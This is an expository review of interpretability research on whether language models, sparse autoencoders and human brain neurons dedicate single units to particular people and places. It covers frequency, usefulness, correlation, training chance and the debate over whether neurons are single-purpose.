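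Even if a concept has a direction, most of the activity along it may come from another concept. Suppose a person mentioned once in a million tokens and an equally rare chemical lie at opposite ends of the same axis. Half of the non-zero readings on that axis then come from the person, and their sign distinguishes them from the chemical's. If the person's direction instead partly overlaps with that of a concept that occurs once in a thousand tokens, about 99.9% of the positive readings come from the common concept. Those readings would usually be weaker than the person's, so a high threshold could separate the two, but only if the common concept never crosses it.

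## What besides frequency decides who gets a feature?

Whether a concept gets a feature also depends on how much recognising it helps the network, which other concepts it occurs with, and chance. The evidence is strongest for chance, at least in sparse autoencoders, because retraining one on the same activations changes many of its latents. In small networks trained on Wikipedia text, correlations between concepts affect how they share dimensions. The way training works implies that usefulness matters, but nobody seems to have measured how much it affects which people get features.

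### What a feature is worth

Training favours a feature according to how much it reduces the total loss. This reduction is the concept's frequency multiplied by the average reduction each time the concept occurs. A language model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. Suppose recognising one person doubles the probability of each of the next 30 tokens. This reduces the loss by 30 × ln 2, or about 21, per mention. Suppose recognising another person only raises the probability of a surname from 5% to 50%, which reduces the loss by ln 10, or about 2.3. The second person would have to appear about nine times as often for recognition to reduce the total loss by as much.

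The toy networks of Scherlis and colleagues, in which only sufficiently important features get a whole dimension, behave as this predicts.

An SAE's loss doesn't depend on the text that follows, so a concept's usefulness for predicting that text can't affect the loss directly. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, frequency alone sets the order in which features get latents in the simplest case, because every feature has the same strength. But if features differ in strength, leaving out one of strength *a* adds *a*² to the loss each time it occurs. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, capturing a feature that is half as common but twice as strong therefore reduces the loss twice as much. A useful concept could gain a latent this way if the model represents it more strongly.

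*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) provides the closest evidence from a real model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compensate, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, so the latents that SAEs find reliably matter more than their frequency suggests. This doesn't establish that SAEs find them because they matter, and it is weak evidence about which features GPT-2 forms in the first place.

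### How salience could affect a network

Goh and colleagues suspected that people who provoke intense reactions are more likely to have a neuron in CLIP. CLIP has no emotions, so these reactions can affect it only through what people photograph and write. They make a person appear more often, and they can also make each appearance more informative. A photograph of a crowd burning an effigy may have a caption about a trade dispute, and a model that recognises who the effigy depicts can predict that caption better. In text, a divisive politician's name makes particular slogans, allies and insults more likely to follow, whereas a name in a list of marathon results predicts little about the next line.

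But strong reactions alone would not be enough to give a politician a dedicated feature. If people wrote the same insults about every divisive politician, one shared feature for divisive politicians would reduce the loss almost as much as a separate feature for each. Separate features help only where the text depends on which politician it is about.

No published study seems to separate salience from frequency. One way to do it would be to train small language models on ordinary text with invented people added, some of whom appear 1,000 times and others 10,000 times. At each frequency, there would be three groups:

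- people with emotional passages specific to them, including their own enemies, slogans and scandals;
- people with similar emotional passages but with the names shuffled, so that a name predicts nothing about the text around it;
- people with calm passages that are specific to them.

The researchers would train each model from several random starting points, then look for neurons and directions that pass selectivity and ablation tests. If only frequency matters, the three groups should get features equally often. If usefulness matters, people with specific passages should get features more often than those with shuffled names. Any remaining difference between the emotional and calm passages would need another explanation, such as one kind of text being easier to predict.

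### Concepts that occur together

A network doesn't need separate directions for two concepts that always occur together, because it never has to tell them apart. If they just tend to occur together, separate directions help only when one appears without the other.

An SAE with too few latents partly merges such concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the smallest case, an SAE with one latent and two features. Suppose feature A occurs on 40% of inputs and feature B on 10%, always together with A. A latent that points exactly along A misses B every time, so its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent to include about 0.3 as much of B as of A lowers the error to 0.07. A latent for a president could include some of the vice-president for the same reason. When A and B occurred together less often than chance would predict, the latent contained a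 negative amount of B.

With two latents, the SAE separated features that were merely correlated. But real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and colleagues looked for merging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 by adding 64 latents and checking whether the existing ones shifted along the new directions. They found some merging at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the larger dictionaries.

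Correlation also affects how networks themselves arrange features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took passages from Wikipedia and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. They then trained a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues to compress these 10,000 yes-or-no values into *m* numbers and rebuild them. Before the ReLU, the network's reading of word *i* is

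|*wᵢ*|² *xᵢ* + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*) *xⱼ* + *bᵢ*

The middle term is interference from other words. This interference would be noise if words occurred independently. But if words *i* and *j* tend to occur together, a positive overlap between their directions makes the presence of *j* count as evidence for *i*.

The network relied heavily on related words to recover "Beatles", which Prieto and colleagues note is too rare to get a nearly independent dimension. It hardly recovered the word when no other word was present, but recovered it fairly well in real passages. Context improved the reading in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative constant and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

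They also tested how much each word depends on the ReLU. A word is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others but a weighted sum of the *m* numbers can recover it. It is in non-linear superposition if recovering it takes a further step, such as a ReLU that removes interference. In a network with *m* = 800, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The layer could have given each of those 522 words its own dimension, but they still overlapped with other words.

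The months of the year formed a circle, with January near February and December, because neighbouring months often appear in the same passages. "Christmas" lay close to December. As the layer widened, the months lost this order and moved towards right angles with one another. The Roman numerals from I to X were still in order at that width and lost it only in wider layers, so widening a layer separates some correlated groups before others. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because the two groups may also differ in frequency.

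Weight decay makes such sharing more likely. A network that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If correlations allowed it to recover the words without the ReLU, the total could be as low as *m*. Related words clustered together at *m* = 200 and less clearly at *m* = 800, but adding weight decay at *m* = 800 brought the clusters back. The toy network only rebuilds lists of words, so these results show that correlation can affect features but don't measure how much it does so in a full language model.

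### Two concepts on one neuron by accident

A neuron can also respond to two unrelated features even when the layer has enough neurons to give each its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. A network's initial weights are random, so each neuron responds slightly more to some features than to others. Training strengthens the response of the neuron that responds most to a feature, and any pressure to keep few neurons active weakens the other neurons' responses to that feature. If one neuron happens to respond most to two features, training may strengthen both responses.

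In a layer with *m* neurons, the chance that two given features start on the same neuron is 1/*m*. With *n* features, the expected number of such pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). A layer with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons would have about 50, even though it has ten neurons for every feature. Roughly half of these pairs, those in which the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, should still share a neuron after training.

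This estimate assumes that the two features never occur together, so sharing a neuron causes no interference. If they sometimes did, training might separate them. Shi and colleagues also point out that you can't tell from a neuron's responses alone whether it is polysemantic by accident or because the layer had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

Training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), also matter. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response across all the features, presented one at a time. Networks that differed only in learning rate reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest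 learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another 5 had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. If a network has no neuron dedicated to a particular person, the reason may be how engineers trained it rather than anything about the person.

Jermyn and colleagues also varied how often the features occurred. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked at a frequency of about 0.03, when an average input contained 16 features. At a frequency of about 0.25, the average input contained 128 features, twice as many as the 64 numbers used to represent them, and almost no neurons were monosemantic.

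The decline below 0.03 had a different cause. To encourage monosemantic neurons, the researchers had given every neuron a negative constant that faded during training. Networks took longer to learn rare features, so most of the constant had faded by the time they did. When it faded more slowly, more monosemantic neurons formed. The peak therefore doesn't mean that concepts rarer than 3%, which include nearly every person and place, are less likely to get a neuron. All the features in each network were also equally common, so the experiment doesn't compare common and rare concepts within one network.

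In networks where some features were more common than others, monosemantic neurons kept forming after the loss was no longer noticeably falling. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that these neurons were for the rarest features. If so, whether a rare concept gets its own neuron may also depend on how long the network is trained.

### How far dictionaries agree

To see how much chance affects dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on a small Pythia model, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Any two SAEs shared about 42% of their latents, and about 35% of the latents in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations.

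Agreement is higher in some settings. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched the latents of independently trained TopK SAEs on the same Pythia model and found an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. This is an average similarity rather than a share of matching latents, so it doesn't contradict the 42%. They also used a dictionary half as large and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Their results show how strongly agreement depends on frequency:

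| Times a latent fires per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to its match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A latent for someone who accounts for one token in a million would be in the first row. Similarity varied widely within that row, so some rare latents still had close matches. Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched latents that fired more often than latents present in all nine SAEs, so frequency does not perfectly predict which latents have matches.

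More training reduces the differences between SAEs but doesn't remove them. In the GPT-2 experiment, 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same region of the activation space, though their individual directions differed. The SAEs seem to have divided up the same information in different ways, so if one dictionary has a latent for a person and another doesn't, the second may still capture the same information with other latents.

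Some of the disagreement comes from the SAE's design. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty had fewer than 1% unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less well than TopK SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that controls how often each latent fires. This method produced more consistent latents than TopK without the loss in reconstruction quality.

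Checking for stability can also identify the interpretable-looking latents that SAEs find in untrained networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared from one SAE to the next.

### Predictions that frequency alone does not make

If usefulness also matters, a politician whose name affects what people write next should be more likely to have a feature than a footballer who appears just as often but mostly in team line-ups. If only frequency mattered, the two would be equally likely to have one.

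Because of correlation, someone who usually appears with a more famous associate should share features with that associate, even if other people who appear equally often have their own. This may be one reason CLIP represents Mike Pence partly with the Trump neuron. A network trained on later data, in which the two men appeared apart more often, should separate them more clearly even if Pence appeared just as often overall.

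If chance helps decide which concepts get their own neurons, retraining a network on the same data should change which ones do, especially among those that only just got one. Retraining could also help show why two concepts share a neuron. If correlation is the cause, the concepts should be related and should tend to share one in every retrained network. If the random starting weights are the cause, the concepts will usually be unrelated, and in the next network each will probably share a neuron with a different concept or with none.

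## Are neurons more single-purpose than researchers believed?

Neurons in recent language models seem more single-purpose than researchers believed a few years ago, at least when they fire strongly. Several studies from the autumn of 2026 support this, most of them from Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. But a neuron's purpose is usually broader than one person or place, so these studies don't show that most entities have their own neuron.

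### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to explain neurons, and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

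A year later, Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that 82% of the sampled latents had no well-correlated neuron. They also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents and saw almost no resemblance in meaning. Finally, they had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random neurons and 100 random latents, then use each explanation to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents.

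### Why a feature might line up with a neuron

A small example shows why features might line up with neurons when each neuron applies its own ReLU. Suppose a layer of two neurons has to pass on two features, A and B. If each feature has its own neuron, the layer outputs (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for both.

If the two features are rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron receives (A + B)/√2 and the second receives (A − B)/√2. When both features occur at strength 1, the outputs are 1.41 and 0. When B occurs alone at strength 2, the second neuron receives −1.41, which the ReLU replaces with zero. The outputs are again 1.41 and 0, so later layers can't distinguish the two cases.

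*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a more general result about networks that learn the same task. Their individual neurons must match up if a simple linear relationship connects their activations both before and after the ReLUs, and the task is hard enough to make real use of the ReLUs. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) comes closer to explaining single-concept neurons. It proves that if only a few underlying causes are active at a time and activations can't be negative, each neuron in the best code lines up with one cause. Named entities fit the first condition well, since any text mentions very few of them.

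Real language models only partly fit these theories. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out that an axis can have a special role without representing a single concept. It also finds that independently trained models have similar patterns along individual coordinates of the residual stream, the running representation of the text that every layer reads from and adds to. The argument about ReLUs doesn't directly explain these patterns, because no function acts on those coordinates one by one, but the neurons that write to the residual stream might explain them.

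### The argument that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published the essay in October 2026 as an informal working hypothesis, and argues in it that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published example.

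Inception's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames problems in the network's design and says weak tools made them look worse. After some ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If neurons for people follow the same pattern, a small model might have one neuron for American politicians, and a larger model might have separate neurons for the best-known ones. Similarly, some CLIP models had a Europe neuron that seemed to cover the United Kingdom. Superposition instead predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things that rarely occur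 together.

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron keeps adding responses that resemble one it already has. One neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic. CLIP's neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip may have developed this way, as may the Qwen neuron for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid.

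In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many recent models multiply two weighted sums, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would therefore count as two single-purpose poles. Counting poles separately is reasonable, since later layers can use the sign to tell the jobs apart, but it makes the 90% hard to compare with older figures for whole neurons.

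The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the raters consider. The model's Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, much as CLIP's does. Its Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata counts these responses as part of a single purpose, but someone using the Trump neuron to find mentions of Trump would count its weak responses as false positives.

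Strong activations can mislead too. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. Ratings like Cammarata's would therefore be more convincing if the raters also judged examples for random directions, without knowing which examples came from neurons.

### What neurons do when they fire strongly

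*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, measures effects as well as readability. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

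Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's firings into modes, based on which other neurons caused it to fire and which used its output. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Colorado gets tornadoes, so this may be recursive generalization, or the two may share a neuron by chance. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

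Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. A second model could use a description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage. But random text is an easy comparison, so the description "Colorado" could do well on the first test even if the neuron responded just as strongly to Utah.

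*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed reply to the sparsity result, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The average neuron in the largest model is therefore needed on about one token in five. No person or place comes up nearly that often, so most of the neurons needed on a typical token must have much more general functions. A few neurons could still be specific to one entity, since they wouldn't show up in the average.

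inneratom-ai also found that the router may make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so part of the sorting has happened before they fire. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. The post doesn't report this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the router's choice depends much less on the token.

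### What neurons write

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a single effect, because its activation changes only the strength and sign of what it writes to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap studied these outputs with the J-lens, an Anthropic technique for reading the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers.

The neuron that adds "John" for both the Gospel writer and John the Ripper shows why outputs matter. The two inputs have little in common except the name, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

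Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. These results are good evidence that neurons rarely write arbitrary mixtures. But the 1% figure covers only concepts added at the same time, so it would miss a neuron that adds one concept when positive and another when negative. The "John" neuron also counts as single-purpose by this measure, although it is used for two different Johns.

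Their results on facts also suggest that a model can store facts about a person without relying on one neuron. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This seems to conflict with the work on entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, where Yona and colleagues removed most of the model's recall about Obama by changing one neuron. However, they reversed and amplified that neuron, which disrupts a model more than silencing it does. Differences between the models may also contribute. The "John" neuron is in a version of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in which the search for entity cells worked worst.

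### Latents that match a neuron

Few of Sonnet's latents matched a neuron, which is surprising if neurons are so readable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) suggest a reason in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. They counted a latent as matching a neuron if the latent's input weights and output direction both pointed in nearly the same direction as the neuron's.

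In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, matching latents made up 37.1% of the dictionary but 82.8% of all latent activations. In the smallest model, the figures were 5.9% and 57.9%. Matching latents fired more than ten times as often as the others on average, so the answer depends heavily on whether we count latents or activations. Templeton and colleagues counted latents. They also compared a middle layer of Sonnet with the neurons before it. In a mid-sized Gemma 3 model, matching latents became common only about halfway through the network.

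Correlation can also understate how well a neuron detects a rare feature. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on one token in 10,000, and a neuron's activation jumps to about 10 on exactly those tokens. On all other tokens, the neuron fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The neuron would be an excellent detector at a high threshold, but its correlation with the latent would be only about 0.2, because the fluctuations account for most of its variance. This effect can't explain the whole result for Sonnet, since the best-matching neurons also looked unrelated on inspection.

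Neurons may also explain why some latents reappear when researchers retrain a dictionary from a different random starting point. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 9,800 with a close match in the retrained dictionary, and 7,600 of these (78%) also matched a neuron. They conclude that only latents that match neurons recur reliably. But in their largest dictionary, which had a million latents, only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring latents (48%) matched a neuron. Large dictionaries are also the most likely to have latents for rare people and places.

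### Dedicated neurons and reused neurons

A neuron can have a clear purpose in every context without being dedicated to any entity. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that the model repeatedly uses together. One group of seven neurons copies entity names from earlier in the text but doesn't represent any particular name. In one example, silencing these neurons made the model predict the word "location" when it should have repeated the file name "Delta.exe".

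Several neurons can also serve the same function. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, each in a different layer, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". Those six layers contain 86,016 neurons, including four others that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts. Keeping only these four and the six left the model's predictions nearly unchanged on most prompts that end in "an". Removing all six changed the predictions substantially, but removing any one of them barely changed them. If a famous person has several redundant neurons like these, a researcher who removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none mattered.

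Small groups like these explain only part of what the model does. A group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

Evidence suggests that latents are more single-purpose than neurons for rare and specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and found the neuron and the latent that best detected each one. The passage that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents but close to 0% of the neurons. The neurons still detected the phrases well, with an average score of 0.988 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they responded even more strongly to other text.

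Most people's names are also two-word phrases, so a neuron that detects a name well may not be dedicated to that person either. But names predict more about the surrounding text than most phrases do, which could make dedicated neurons more common for them. The result was also less extreme for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. Such models have many more neurons, so this fits Cammarata's view that neurons become more specific when a network has more room. The router's sorting could also have contributed.

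### Does this rule out superposition?

Single-purpose neurons could coexist with superposition elsewhere in a model. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts that a typical well-trained language model uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its layers of neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a model could have a neuron dedicated to one person, with an output that still overlaps with other features in the residual stream. This would be consistent with both the readable neurons and the millions of latents that SAEs find in Sonnet's residual stream.

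Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, so finding fewer of them doesn't disprove it. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much superposition and the other proposed causes contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

The results may also depend on the text that researchers use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing the Goodfire claims on unusual text such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. People who are rarely written about pose a similar problem, because an ordinary sample of text may not mention them.

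Researchers could test recursive generalization by asking raters how closely the two things in a pair are related. Some pairs would be things that activate the same neuron, and others would combine things from two different neurons. Raters wouldn't know which were which. If Cammarata is right, the same-neuron pairs should be clearly more related, even when they involve weak activations. If networks mostly combine unrelated things that rarely occur together, the same-neuron pairs should look no more related than the mixed ones.

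For entities, researchers could choose a list of people in advance, from rarely to frequently mentioned, and use half of the passages to find the best neuron for each person. On the other half, they would measure how much of the neuron's total effect on the model's predictions comes from text about that person. The comparison text should include people with the same surname or job, since they are the most likely to cause false alarms. Repeating this on several sizes of one model family would show whether general neurons split into neurons for particular people as models grow, as Cammarata's car neurons did.

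## Which concepts do single neurons in the human brain respond to?

Single neurons in the human brain respond to particular people, landmarks, animals and objects, most often ones that matter personally to the individual. Pictures of relatives are more likely to get a response than pictures of celebrities, and celebrities more likely than strangers. Pictures of the researchers running the experiments are also more likely to get a response than pictures of celebrities, although participants have known the researchers for only a few days, so lifetime exposure can't be the whole explanation. All of this evidence comes from people with epilepsy, who typically see about 100 pictures in a session. A neuron that responds to only one of those pictures may well respond to dozens of things that weren't shown.

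### Recording single neurons in patients

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate it, they first implant electrodes deep in the brain and monitor the patient for up to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use this period to record single neurons. They run wires 40 micrometres thick through the hollow electrode, so that the ends stick out a few millimetres beyond its tip. The wires pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons produce.

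Doctors choose the recording sites for medical reasons, often in the medial temporal lobe, where some forms of epilepsy begin. This region includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortices, and people need it to remember facts and events. The recordings therefore provide much more evidence about this region than about the rest of the brain.

One wire usually picks up spikes from several neurons, so software has to sort them by shape. In one 16-minute recording, a wire in the hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes. One group, with 4% of the spikes, came from a neuron that responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, with 1%, came from a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal, and this response was not visible until the software separated the spikes. When the software can't separate neighbouring neurons, researchers treat them together as a "multi-unit".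 A multi-unit that responds to two people may be two neurons that each respond to a different one of them.

Researchers hold a screening session of about half an hour to find out what the neurons respond to. The patient looks at around 100 pictures on a laptop, each shown six times for one second, in shuffled order. The pictures include celebrities, landmarks, animals, and the patient's relatives and friends, and researchers adapt the set to each patient's interests. In later sessions, they focus on the pictures that neurons responded to.

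Screening tests a neuron only on the pictures in the set, so a neuron that responds much more strongly to one picture may also respond to things that weren't shown, and a neuron that stays silent may have a preferred concept that was missing from the set. The number of pictures also affects how selective neurons look. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* found that 45% of hippocampal neurons responded significantly more to one picture than to all the others, but it used only about six pictures and notes that its definition of selectivity is narrow and applies only to those images.

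Even a very selective neuron also fires when its preferred concept isn't shown. Rey and colleagues describe a neuron in the hippocampus that responded to Stonehenge. In a session with 12 pictures, each shown 35 times, 45% of its spikes came during the Stonehenge trials, compared with the 8% expected if it had fired equally in every trial. The other 55% came when the patient was looking at something else.

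### From photographs to names

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known recordings. The researchers screened eight patients, then showed them three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. A unit counted as responsive if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting average, with at least two spikes. Of 993 units, 132 met this standard, responding on average to 2.8% of the pictures.

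The researchers then tested whether a unit responded to a person or thing rather than to one photograph of it. They scored how well the unit's firing separated pictures of that person or thing from all the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To pass, a unit had to score higher than it did for each of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed: 38 for people, 6 for landmarks, 5 for animals and 2 for foods.

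One neuron fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and was nearly silent for almost everything else, including pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. Responses to both an individual and the individual's name were the strongest evidence that any unit represented more than appearance, but only eight of the 132 responsive units showed them.

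In 2009, Quian Quiroga and colleagues added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. A passage quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a hippocampal neuron that fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey, her written name, and her name spoken by a computer. It also fired, though less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in another patient's entorhinal cortex responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms and to nothing else in the session.

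These responses seem to depend on what the patient believes the picture shows. One multi-unit in the 2005 study responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had also identified as the Opera House. It also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". In other experiments that Rey and colleagues review, researchers flashed pictures so briefly that patients recognised them only some of the time. The neurons fired when the patient recognised the person but not otherwise, even though the picture and its duration were the same. *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result with morphed faces, where firing depended on which person the patient perceived.

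### Estimating how many concepts share a cell

Researchers call a neuron that responds to one person or thing across pictures and names a concept cell. To estimate how many concepts such a cell really serves, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, started from its sparseness *a*, the probability that a randomly chosen neuron responds to a randomly chosen picture. If a neuron sees *S* pictures and responds to *s* of them, and every value of *a* was equally plausible beforehand, the probability density of *a* is

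*p*(*a* | *s*) = (*S* + 1) · [*S*! / (*s*! (*S* − *s*)!)] · *aˢ* (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

This curve peaks at 1% for a neuron that responds to one of 100 pictures, and at zero for a neuron that responds to none. Even when the curve peaks at zero, its average is about 1%, because 100 pictures are too few to rule out that the neuron responds to one picture in a hundred. Most recorded neurons respond to none of the pictures, so averaging the curves would make the neurons look less selective than they are.

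Waydo and colleagues therefore analysed each session as a whole. If *N* neurons respond independently, the probability that a picture gets a response from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*

The researchers counted how many pictures triggered a response in each session and worked out which values of *a* would make that count likely. Across 1,425 units from 11 patients, the average estimate was 0.54% with the five-standard-deviation threshold and 1.2% with a looser threshold of three. They concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

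They then assumed that the region has about a billion neurons and that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 different objects. Multiplying the number of neurons by *a* gives the number of cells that respond to a typical concept, and multiplying the number of objects by *a* gives the number of concepts that a typical cell responds to. The table shows the results for the two estimates and for the 0.1% that Discover (2009) attributes to later calculations by Quian Quiroga's group.

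| Sparseness | Cells per concept | Concepts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | 10–30 |
| 0.54% | 5 million | 50–150 |
| 1.2% | 12 million | 120–360 |

The calculation assumes that all neurons are equally selective, which only partly fits the recordings. With *a* at 0.54%, in a typical session of 42 units and 88 pictures, about 18 pictures should get a response and 16 units should respond. The actual averages were 16 pictures but only 8 units, so some neurons must respond to many more concepts than others. The figure of 50 to 150 is an average that may describe few actual cells.

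Waydo and colleagues also expect the estimate to be too high overall. Electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session, and these may outnumber the ones they detect. The pictures were also familiar to the patients, which probably made responses more common. However, some of the unresponsive units may have nothing to do with recognising things, which would make the estimate too low. Leaving out half of them raised it from 0.54% to 0.9%.

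### The case against grandmother cells

Jerry Lettvin introduced the term "grandmother cell" in 1969 for a neuron that alone represents one person or object. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga finds similar ideas in William James's "pontifical" cells, Jerzy Konorski's "gnostic" units and Horace Barlow's "cardinal" cells. The 2005 recordings revived interest in the idea, although Quian Quiroga and his coauthors rejected it in the paper that reported them. He and three of those coauthors rejected it again in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008).

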